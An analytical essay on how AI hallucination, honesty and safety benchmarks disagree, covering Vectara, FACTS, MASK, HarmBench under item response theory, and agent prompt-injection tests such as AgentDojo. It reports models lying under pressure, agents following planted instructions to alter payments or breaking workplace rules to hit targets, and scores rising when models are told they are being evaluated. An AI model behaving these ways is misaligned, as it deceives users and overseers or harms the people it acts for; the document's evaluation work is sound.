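How well a summary test measures truthfulness in general is disputed. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company's page for the older version of the test, describes the rate as a good analogue for how truthful models are overall. Fan and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on whether a model follows the instruction to use only the text. I think this objection matters little to a company whose product finds documents and has a model answer from them, because an unsupported sentence is a problem for that product whatever caused it. But the objection is a good reason not to treat the rate as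 a measure of truthfulness in general.

### What happened when Vectara replaced its articles

Until late 2025, Vectara tested models on 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, and calculated hallucination rates from the 831 that every model had summarized. In August 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a rate of 1.4%, or about 12 bad summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had a rate of 2.9%, or about 24 bad summaries, and ranked 44th. The gap only just exceeds the margin of error if we treat the scores as independent.

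Because the best models were scoring about the same, Vectara replaced the documents with a larger set. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity, including a page from a processor's reference manual. The table gives the rates before and after the change.

| Model | Old articles | New articles |
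|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite now ranked first. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, which had been ahead of it on the old articles, were well behind, even though the same company was measuring the same property with the same kind of task. A model's faithfulness to a short news story was a poor predictor of its faithfulness to a long contract or manual.

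The new articles may not explain the whole change, because Vectara also rewrote the prompt. The old prompt told the model to stick to the passage but set no length limit and didn't explicitly forbid inference. The reasoning setting for GPT-5 may also have differed. On the old articles, GPT-5 had a rate of 4.9% at minimal reasoning effort, so the setting alone can change the rate by a few points. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same models on the old articles with the new prompt.

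### Searching the web and continuing the conversation

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without looking things up. To identify the first film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, for example, a model has to find out who created the series, find a list of that person's films, and compare the release dates. Every model uses the same search engine, so the scores reflect how well each model searches and reads. Gemini 3 Pro led with 83.8%, ahead of GPT-5 with 77.7%.

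HalluHard is closer to how people use a chatbot for research. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge looks for each source, reads its full text where possible, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source is wrong or doesn't support the claim. In the programming questions, where citations are rare, the judge checks for made-up software packages and functions.

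On HalluHard without web search, Gemini 3 Pro had an average hallucination rate of 61.9% and GPT-5 had 71.8%. Yet Fan and colleagues report that models in the GPT-5 family can have rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, an older test that also asks for long answers but covers well-documented topics. HalluHard covers obscure topics, and its citation rule counts a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination.

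Turning on web search lowered the rates and also changed which model was ahead:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning on) | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The results for research questions suggest why. With search, both models gave a wrong reference for 6% to 7% of their claims, but the cited source failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims, against 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2 tended to cite research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference. If so, part of Opus's advantage comes from choosing sources it could read, which helps users but isn't the same as knowing more. For someone who will use the model with search, the ranking with search on is more relevant. Even then, the average can mislead a programmer, because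 search raised Opus's rate on the programming questions from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Single-question tests can't measure how hallucination rates change during a conversation. In the three subjects with citations, the rates rose as the conversation went on. The models could see their earlier answers, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first answer came up again later. In programming, the rates fell, apparently because users' requests become narrower as a project goes on, from "build this" to "fix this function".

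### How the order changes within FACTS

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the full FACTS suite in December 2025. Besides Parametric, Search and Multimodal, it includes FACTS Grounding, in which the model must answer a request using only a supplied document. Grounding resembles Vectara's test, but it includes questions and rewriting tasks as well as summaries, and an answer too vague to be useful counts as wrong. The table shows seven of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Scores are percentages, with ranks among all 15 in brackets.

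| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 46.1 (2) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 46.9 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3) | 44.1 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (10) | 25.7 (14) | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) |
| o3 | 36.2 (14) | 39.9 (8) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 41.0 (6) | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) |
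| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 (7) | 41.5 (5) | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) |

In Google's own FACTS suite, Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, leads on Grounding by five points. If Google had averaged only Grounding and Multimodal, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come first overall, with 60.6 to Gemini 3 Pro's 57.6. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first because of its Parametric and Search scores, so the FACTS result conflicts with Vectara's much less than the two headlines suggest.

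A rank correlation shows how far a model's ability to stick to a document goes with its ability to recall facts. For all 15 models, the squared distances between the ranks on Grounding and Parametric add up to 402. Spearman's coefficient is therefore

ρ = 1 − 6 × 402 / (15 × (15² − 1)) = 0.28

This correlation is weak. Two unrelated rankings of 15 models would give a coefficient at least this far from zero about three times in ten, so the result offers little support for using a faithfulness test in place of a knowledge test.

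The coefficient for Grounding and Search is even lower, at 0.04, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank first and second on Grounding but 13th and last on Search, and without them the coefficient rises to 0.54. The way Google built FACTS Search may have contributed to their low ranks. Its researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and used Gemini models to screen out easy questions in parts of the set. Questions that one model failed will usually be harder for that model, and perhaps for closely related models, than for others.

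Some of the reversals are clearly real, though. The model o3 beat Claude 4 Sonnet by 8.5 points on Search and lost to it by 19.9 points on Grounding, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. The choice between those two models therefore depends on whether the work involves finding facts or staying within a document.

### Honesty as distinct from accuracy

The tests described so far all compare a model's answer with the world or with a document. The MASK benchmark compares it with the model's own beliefs instead. Ren and colleagues ask the model about each fact three times in neutral terms and once under pressure to lie. A language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a simple program compares the results, without counting dodging the question as lying.

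Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten they list, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across the 27 models they compared by the computing power used in training, accuracy rose strongly with computing power (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty fell (−0.60). A buyer who chose the more knowledgeable of two models, assuming it would also be more honest, would often have chosen the less honest one.

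The fall in honesty is less certain than the rise in accuracy. A model can only lie about something it has a belief about, so a small model that knows little has fewer chances to lie. In a post about the benchmark, Ren and colleagues say that other versions of their honesty measure had weaker but still negative correlations with scale. They are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse. They also found that instructing a model to always be honest raised honesty by about 12%, so the score depends partly on the developer's instructions.

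Later results also show that honesty and accuracy are separate. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3% on MASK, while Code World Model, a programming model from Meta, and the others in the comparison scored around 45%. Yet gpt-oss-120b did poorly on AA-Omniscience because it so often gave false answers when it lacked the right one. These results are compatible because a false answer still counts as honest if it matches the model's beliefs.

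Similarly, GPT-5 mini came 14th of 15 on FACTS Parametric, with 16% correct, but scored high for honesty when *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK on 12 models. Its accuracy was low partly because it declined to answer about two thirds of the Parametric questions.

MASK measures one kind of honesty, and a high score may not carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* also had the 12 models play a game in which one player is a secret impostor and must deceive the rest. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini won about as often as the average model as the impostor, and MASK scores didn't reliably predict which models would win. Twelve models are too few to rule out a connection, and because the game requires deception, it isn't clear that an honest model should refuse to deceive.

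Liar's Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, has a different purpose from MASK. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes it as a collection of honest and deceptive answers for testing lie-detection methods. Its scores measure how well a lie detector performs, so they don't show which chatbot is more honest.

### Who publishes the tests

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created FACTS and that Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, came first. As precautions, Google keeps some of the questions private and, on Grounding, uses a judge from OpenAI alongside one of its own. Kaggle runs the tests, but this adds less independence than it might seem to because Google owns Kaggle. The best reason to believe the result is that Gemini 3 Pro also led on AA-Omniscience, which Google didn't make.

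Vectara has a different interest because it sells the detection model that judges the summaries and a product that corrects hallucinations. It advertises both at the end of the post announcing the new leaderboard. High hallucination rates are good for that business, whichever model ranks first. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, also ranked fifth on the old leaderboard. Neither company's interest shows that its ranking is wrong, but a buyer should look for a second test of the same property from someone else.

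Developers also publish hallucination rates for their own models, and outsiders often can't check these figures. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, the announcement gave a rate of 4.2%. Within hours OpenAI changed this to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but the revision changed its rate from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth.

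## What different safety tests measure

Like truthfulness tests, safety tests use different tasks, but some also reward opposite behavior, because one test penalizes compliance and another penalizes over-refusal. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety tests to 192 models to find out which tests agree. The models ranged from small open-weight models to commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

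### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory for human exams. A plain average treats every item alike, while item response theory estimates two properties of each item and one property of each model. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, which on a safety test means its tendency to respond in the way the test rewards. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance changes with ability near b.

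Suppose two harmful requests have the same difficulty, b = 0, and two models have abilities of 1 and −1. If the first request has a discrimination of 3, the models pass it 95% and 5% of the time. If the second has a discrimination of 0.5, they pass it 62% and 38% of the time. The first request is much better for identifying the stricter model, yet a plain average weights both equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight tests.

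### Eight tests and three factors

The researchers fitted this formula to each test separately, which gave every model eight ability scores. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to look for a few underlying scales (factors) that could produce the correlations between the tests. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

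| Test | What it is meant to reward | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
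| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase search | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Safe handling of health requests | Phrase search | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). If abilities are roughly normally distributed, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank about 85% of model pairs in the same order, while HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard rank about three quarters of pairs in opposite orders.

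### What happens when a model refuses more

Suppose a model scores 70 on each of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Its developer makes it more cautious, and it gains 20 points on each of the first two tests but loses 20 on the third. Its average rises from 70 to 77 because the first two tests measure nearly the same thing, so the average counts the gain twice. An average of all eight tests has a similar bias, since five are meant to reward refusing harmful requests and only OR-Bench-Hard is meant to penalize refusing harmless ones.

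An instruction can make a model stricter without retraining. In one experiment, researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction accompanied every item, it raised ability on HarmBench's direct requests by a median of 1.69. That increase would raise a model's chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. Two evaluators could therefore rank the same model quite differently if only one of them used a cautious system message.

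Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scale raises the average correlation between the three tests from −0.18 to +0.78, and the combined score becomes a good measure of strictness. But strictness isn't the same as safety, and a buyer would normally want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Such models can exist, because a correlation of −0.7 leaves about half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. A buyer can find them by looking at the two scores separately, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend.

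### How far to trust the factors

The opposition between refusal and over-refusal is the best supported of these results, since it also appeared when the researchers analyzed all the items together instead of first scoring each test. The other two factors are less certain. Some statistical criteria favored two factors over three, and the researchers' robust conclusion is that there are at least two.

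The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The two correlate at 0.52, but the results don't explain why Do-Not-Answer groups with TruthfulQA instead of with the other refusal tests. The researchers say that the factor names summarize patterns in the data and may not be validated constructs. TruthfulQA scores were also unstable in this setup. When the researchers collected answers again from the same services, a median of 25% of TruthfulQA verdicts changed, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer.

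In the contextual harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC may correlate partly because they share a judging method. They are the only two tests that the researchers scored by searching for phrases. Models that use standard refusal phrases would do well on both, whatever else the tests had in common. The study can't separate this explanation from a real similarity in the harms.

One service gave different TruthfulQA verdicts on 34% of items after two months, far more than its normal variation of 2%, so something behind the model's name had changed. Two evaluators who test "the same model" a few months apart may be testing different systems. If their results conflict, comparing the test dates is a good first step.

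### More than one property inside HarmBench

A single test can also mix several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could account for 81 models' results on HarmBench, one of five tests that Stanford University's HELM Safety suite averages into a single score.

The 398 HarmBench items in this analysis were of three kinds: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted item response models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. The best item response model with a single ability for each language model assigned the hidden results a geometric mean probability of 72%. One with a separate ability for each kind of item raised this to 77%, and it did better in all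 five random splits of the data.

Much of the difference came from copyright. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on the longer scenarios, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright items. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it. A model that hasn't memorized the text can pass without detecting any harm. Responses to copyright requests were also the least stable in Larsen's repeated runs of Llama 3.1 8B.

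Two models can therefore have the same HarmBench score and very different weaknesses. For example, one model could pass 90% of the harmful requests, whether direct or set in a scenario, and none of the copyright items. Another could pass 60% of the harmful requests and 89% of the copyright items. Both would score about 67%, but most people worried about weapons or fraud would consider the first model safer.

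When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the typical probability rose only from 74.6% to 75.7%. A HarmBench score without copyright therefore comes much closer to measuring one thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 HarmBench items, of which 196 were direct requests. The remaining 100 are enough for only one of the other two groups. They probably left out copyright, in which case the two studies' HarmBench scores come from different sets of items.

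The mixture also affects comparisons between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability still performed differently on 13 items. Matching models separately on each kind of item left only one such item. This is consistent with the idea that combining different behaviors created the differences, but matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. Two language models judged the answers, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect score, so a more lenient rule might produce a different structure.

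### Tests that nearly every model passes

HELM Safety includes three other tests of harmful requests, but Stewart and colleagues couldn't use them for this analysis because the models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. When most models score close to the maximum on three tests, averaging those tests with HarmBench mostly reproduces the HarmBench order, even though the average looks like broad evidence.

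Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one of these tests, Anthropic Red Team. They argue that item response theory can still separate such models, since scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can correspond to very different abilities. On a test of 1,000 items, those scores mean 43 failures and one failure. That difference matters to anyone concerned with rare failures, but rounding to whole percentages makes it look small. When two models have three and five failures, their order is close to random.

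### A study of agents with a suspicious column

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) make the most dramatic claim of disagreement in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They ran 12 models on four agent safety tests and concluded that the tests' rankings were no more alike than random ones. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful tasks, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure resistance to prompt injection. ODCV-Bench has 40 workplace scenarios in which breaking an ethical or legal rule would help the agent meet a target.

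The table shows eight of the 12 models. Higher scores are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
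| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which extends rank correlation to more than two rankings. To calculate it, add up each model's ranks across the m tests. If the tests agree, the totals for the n models are far apart, because the same models keep coming first and last. If the tests disagree, the totals are close together. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. Then, without ties,

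W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same rank total. Four unrelated rankings give 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, which is below that average. Two columns of the table may explain the low value.

InjecAgent hardly distinguishes between the models. Ten of the 12 scored zero, and Grok 4.20's score of 0.02 means one attack in 50 succeeded. Li and colleagues had already switched to a stronger version of the attacks because the basic version gave near-zero results for most models.

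According to the table, all 250 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against each of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet no InjecAgent attack succeeded against any of them. The AgentDojo scale may be reversed, which would mean that these three models resisted every attack. That is a simpler explanation than the one Li and colleagues give, which is that these highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones.

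Li and colleagues calculated the score as 1 minus a value called "security", so the score's meaning depends on what that value measures. In the original test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a security function "checks whether the attacker goal has been met". *Render Before Reading* (2026) likewise describes this check as requiring completion of the attacker's goal. If the function returns 1 when the attacker succeeds, then 1 minus security is the share of attacks that failed.

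Li and colleagues' results include a group of tasks that exists only in the extended version of *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-to-run tests, so they probably used that version. Its Inspect Evals page doesn't make clear whether a higher security score means a safer agent. The page defines security as whether the agent avoided carrying out the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite.

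### What other injection results suggest

Other AgentDojo results make an attack success rate of 100% hard to believe. Inspect Evals reports 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, both older models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports between 0% and 2.2% for six newer models when the attacker has one attempt and a fixed goal. These include Claude Opus 5 at 0.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.8%. If Li and colleagues' column is right, Anthropic's models went from resisting most attacks to resisting none, and then to resisting nearly all of them. The attacks may have differed, but such a swing would still need explaining.

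A public competition gives similar evidence for slightly older models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user as well as work, which lowers the rates.

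*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested some of the same models as Li and colleagues, and its results give mixed evidence on whether the scale in their table is reversed. In a set of injection attacks that included tampering with legal filings, 9.5% or 12.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the software around it, which fits a reversed scale. But 58% or 59% succeeded against GPT-5.4 and only 31% against GPT-OSS-120B, which matches the order in the table as printed. Llama 4 Maverick also fits badly with a reversal, which would make the attack success rate against it 8% on AgentDojo, although 42% of the InjecAgent attacks worked against it.

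Li and colleagues note that four of AgentDojo's task groups rank the models similarly, which they take as evidence that the vulnerability is real. But this agreement doesn't show which end of the scale means more vulnerable, because the four groups would still agree if all their rankings were reversed.

Reversing the AgentDojo column would change the study's main result. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in the table gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. With AgentDojo reversed, these become 0.45 and 0.56, and on all four tests Grok 4.20 is the least safe of the 11 models used to calculate W. Much of the apparent agreement comes from Grok. Without it, the remaining ten models tie on InjecAgent, and the other three tests give a W of 0.48, compared with an average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. Ten models are too few to distinguish this result from chance.

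A reversed scale seems likely, but the published descriptions don't prove it. Someone could settle this by reading the logs of a few attacks the table counts as successful and checking whether the agent sent the money or deleted the file. Until then, W = 0.10 is poor evidence that safety tests disagree.

Some of the study's results don't depend on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were about equally safe on AgentHarm, but on ODCV-Bench Claude broke the rules in 12% of runs and Qwen in 36%, and the margins of error don't overlap. A model that refuses a user's harmful task may still break the rules when it has a target to meet. Wang, Han and colleagues also found differing rankings in their separate audit of agent tests, which didn't use AgentDojo.

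### The attacker's goal can change the ranking

Even two tests of prompt injection can measure different things. *On Task, Off Track* compared fixed-goal attacks with attacks that aim for a wrong result close to what the user wanted. For example, if the user asks an agent to pay a bill, the second kind of attack might plant an instruction to change the amount. This may be harder for the agent to recognize as an attack than an instruction to do something unrelated.

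On AgentDojo, attacks that aimed for a nearby wrong result succeeded far more often than attacks with a fixed goal. With one attempt, they succeeded 3.4% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 6.2% against Kimi K3 and 13.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rates for fixed-goal attacks were between 0.7% and 1.5% for all three models, too close to rank them with any confidence.

On language tasks, which model best resisted attacks depended on the attacker's goal. When the attacker wanted an incorrect result, attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.6%, compared with 19.2% against Claude Opus 5. When the attacker wanted a harmful result, attacks succeeded least often against Claude, at 4.1%. A company worried about corrupted reports and one worried about stolen data could reasonably prefer different models.

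### Safety scores that follow general ability

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A developer could then release a more capable model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. Two safety tests might also disagree because one mostly measures ability, and so favors the largest and newest models, while the other measures something else.

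Later results are less uniform. The apparent link between R-Judge scores and general knowledge weakened as Wang, Han and colleagues added models, and honesty on the MASK benchmark didn't improve with computing power. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between ability and resistance to prompt injection. A buyer can therefore only tell whether a safety score tracks ability by checking that particular test.

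Ability can also make a model look less safe. When Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, they found that more capable models were easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* similarly attributes GPT-OSS-120B's fairly low rate to its limited context (the amount of text it can handle at once), which caused it to miss some of the planted text. WMDP, a multiple-choice test that Spagliardi and colleagues included, has biology questions that cover knowledge related to making weapons. A correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model can get a good safety score because it knows little about the subject.

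An agent that completes few tasks may resist every prompt injection only because it does very little. An evaluator therefore also has to measure whether the agent can do its ordinary work. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 agent-safety tests they surveyed reported only safety. Debenedetti and colleagues also report how many user tasks each agent completes, with and without attacks.

In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in the reported trials under AgentDojo's default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the user's instructions were incomplete. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification, so that inaction was less likely to be mistaken for resistance to attacks. They also used a second count that included harmful actions the agent attempted but failed to complete because it got the details wrong,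 such as trying to send money to a thief but mistyping the account number.

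## How wrong answers and "I don't know" are scored

Even when evaluators agree on the questions and the correct answers, the scoring rule can decide which model ranks first. On November 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' closed-book test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, had a different leader on each of its three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

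### Three measures from one set of answers

A language model acting as judge labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last label covers abstention, in which the model says it doesn't know or declines to guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the three measures from the percentages of questions with each label, which can be written c, p, i and a:

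accuracy = c

net score = c − i

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A partially correct answer neither gains nor loses points. For example, "25" counts as partially correct if the exact figure is 24.8. The judge also treats some hedged replies as abstentions. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, it gets zero even if one of the names is right.

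The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defined it as wrong answers divided by all answers. But it also gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's correct and wrong answers would add up to 142% of all its answers.

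Any one of the three measures can be calculated from the other two. For example, Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is that 22% as a share of the 32% it didn't get right, which is 22/32, or 69%.

Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its wrong answers are therefore 0.11 × (100 − c), and c minus that number is 54. Solving for c gives

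c = (54 + 11) / 1.11 = 58.6

so Carbon was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 37%, compared with 10% for Fable. Fable got about nine more questions in every hundred right than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong.

### The penalty at which the two models change places

Suppose a wrong answer costs L times as much as a right answer earns, and an abstention counts as zero. Then

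score = c − L × i

Accuracy corresponds to L = 0 and the net score to L = 1. The two models tie when 68 − 22L = 58.6 − 4.6L, which gives L = 9.4/17.4, or about 0.54.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 58.6 |
| 0.3 | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| 0.54 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | −20 | 40.3 |

Artificial Analysis rounds its figures to whole numbers, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60. The choice of questions adds some uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a later version of the test might lower the penalty from 1 to 0.5, and at 0.5 these two models would be too close to separate.

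To use the break-even point, a buyer has to estimate L for the job. Suppose a researcher wants the title of a half-remembered paper. A right answer saves ten minutes, and a wrong one wastes three before a search exposes it. L is 0.3, so Fable is the better choice. It probably is too for brainstorming, quiz practice and any other work where checking is quick. Artificial Analysis makes a similar distinction in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the test. The company holds that a model should never make up facts, but that a failed attempt can still be useful in work such as coding a new feature.

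Carbon is the better choice when people will act on an answer without checking it. A clinic that gives a patient the wrong dose, or a law firm that misses a filing deadline, loses far more than half of what a right answer was worth. Fable's score falls below zero once L passes about 3.1, while Carbon's stays above zero until L reaches about 13. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would do better than a model that scores below zero.

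Abstaining can have a cost too. If a customer-service model says it doesn't know, the company may have to pay a person to take the call. Let A be that cost, again as a multiple of what a right answer earns. The penalty to compare with 0.54 is then

(L − A) / (1 + A)

With L = 1 and A = 0.3, this comes to 0.54, so the two models would be about equal. A company that loses a lot from each unanswered question may therefore prefer the model that guesses more, even if it dislikes errors.

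Argon's lead on hallucination rate matters only if the penalty for a wrong answer is much higher. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means Argon got no more than about 48% of the questions right. Even at that maximum, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be about four times the credit for a right one before Argon overtook Carbon, or a little over three times if the rounding favored Argon.

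A model that is right more often and wrong less often than another scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers, so no such calculation is needed.

Some rows in these tables describe more than one model, because Anthropic's service can pass questions that trigger its safety filters to a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, this happened on about 8% of tasks across its main set of tests, which includes AA-Omniscience. The entry for Fable 5.1 also carries the label "fallback".

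### How each measure can mislead

A model can get a low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on its *AA-Omniscience* test in August 2026 was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). This means it answered at most 1% of the questions wrongly. Such a small model is unlikely to know many specialist facts in law or medicine, so it must have declined almost everything. It still had the lowest rate in September, when GPT-6 Astra had the best net score and Fable 5.1 the best accuracy. Vectara guards against this problem by requiring a minimum answer rate for its top 25.

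The hallucination rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse. Suppose a user asks two models 100 questions each and gets 10 wrong answers from each. If the first model gets 80 right, its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. If the second gets 20 right, its rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

The net score has a different problem, because very different models can get the same score. A model that is right on 70% of questions and wrong on 30% scores 40, as does one that is right on 41% and wrong on 1%. A model that abstained every time would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. All of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions. By November 2026, the best models scored so far above zero that abstaining every time would no longer put a model near the top.

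Accuracy has the most serious problem, because it gives the same zero to "I don't know" and to a confident falsehood.

### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A student who is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by leaving it blank. They then imagine a model A that admits uncertainty and never hallucinates, and a similar model B that guesses whenever A would abstain. B scores higher on accuracy. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they unintentionally favor models that guess.

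They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because they think adding more hallucination tests would do little while most other tests still reward guessing. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), examined ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench's rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

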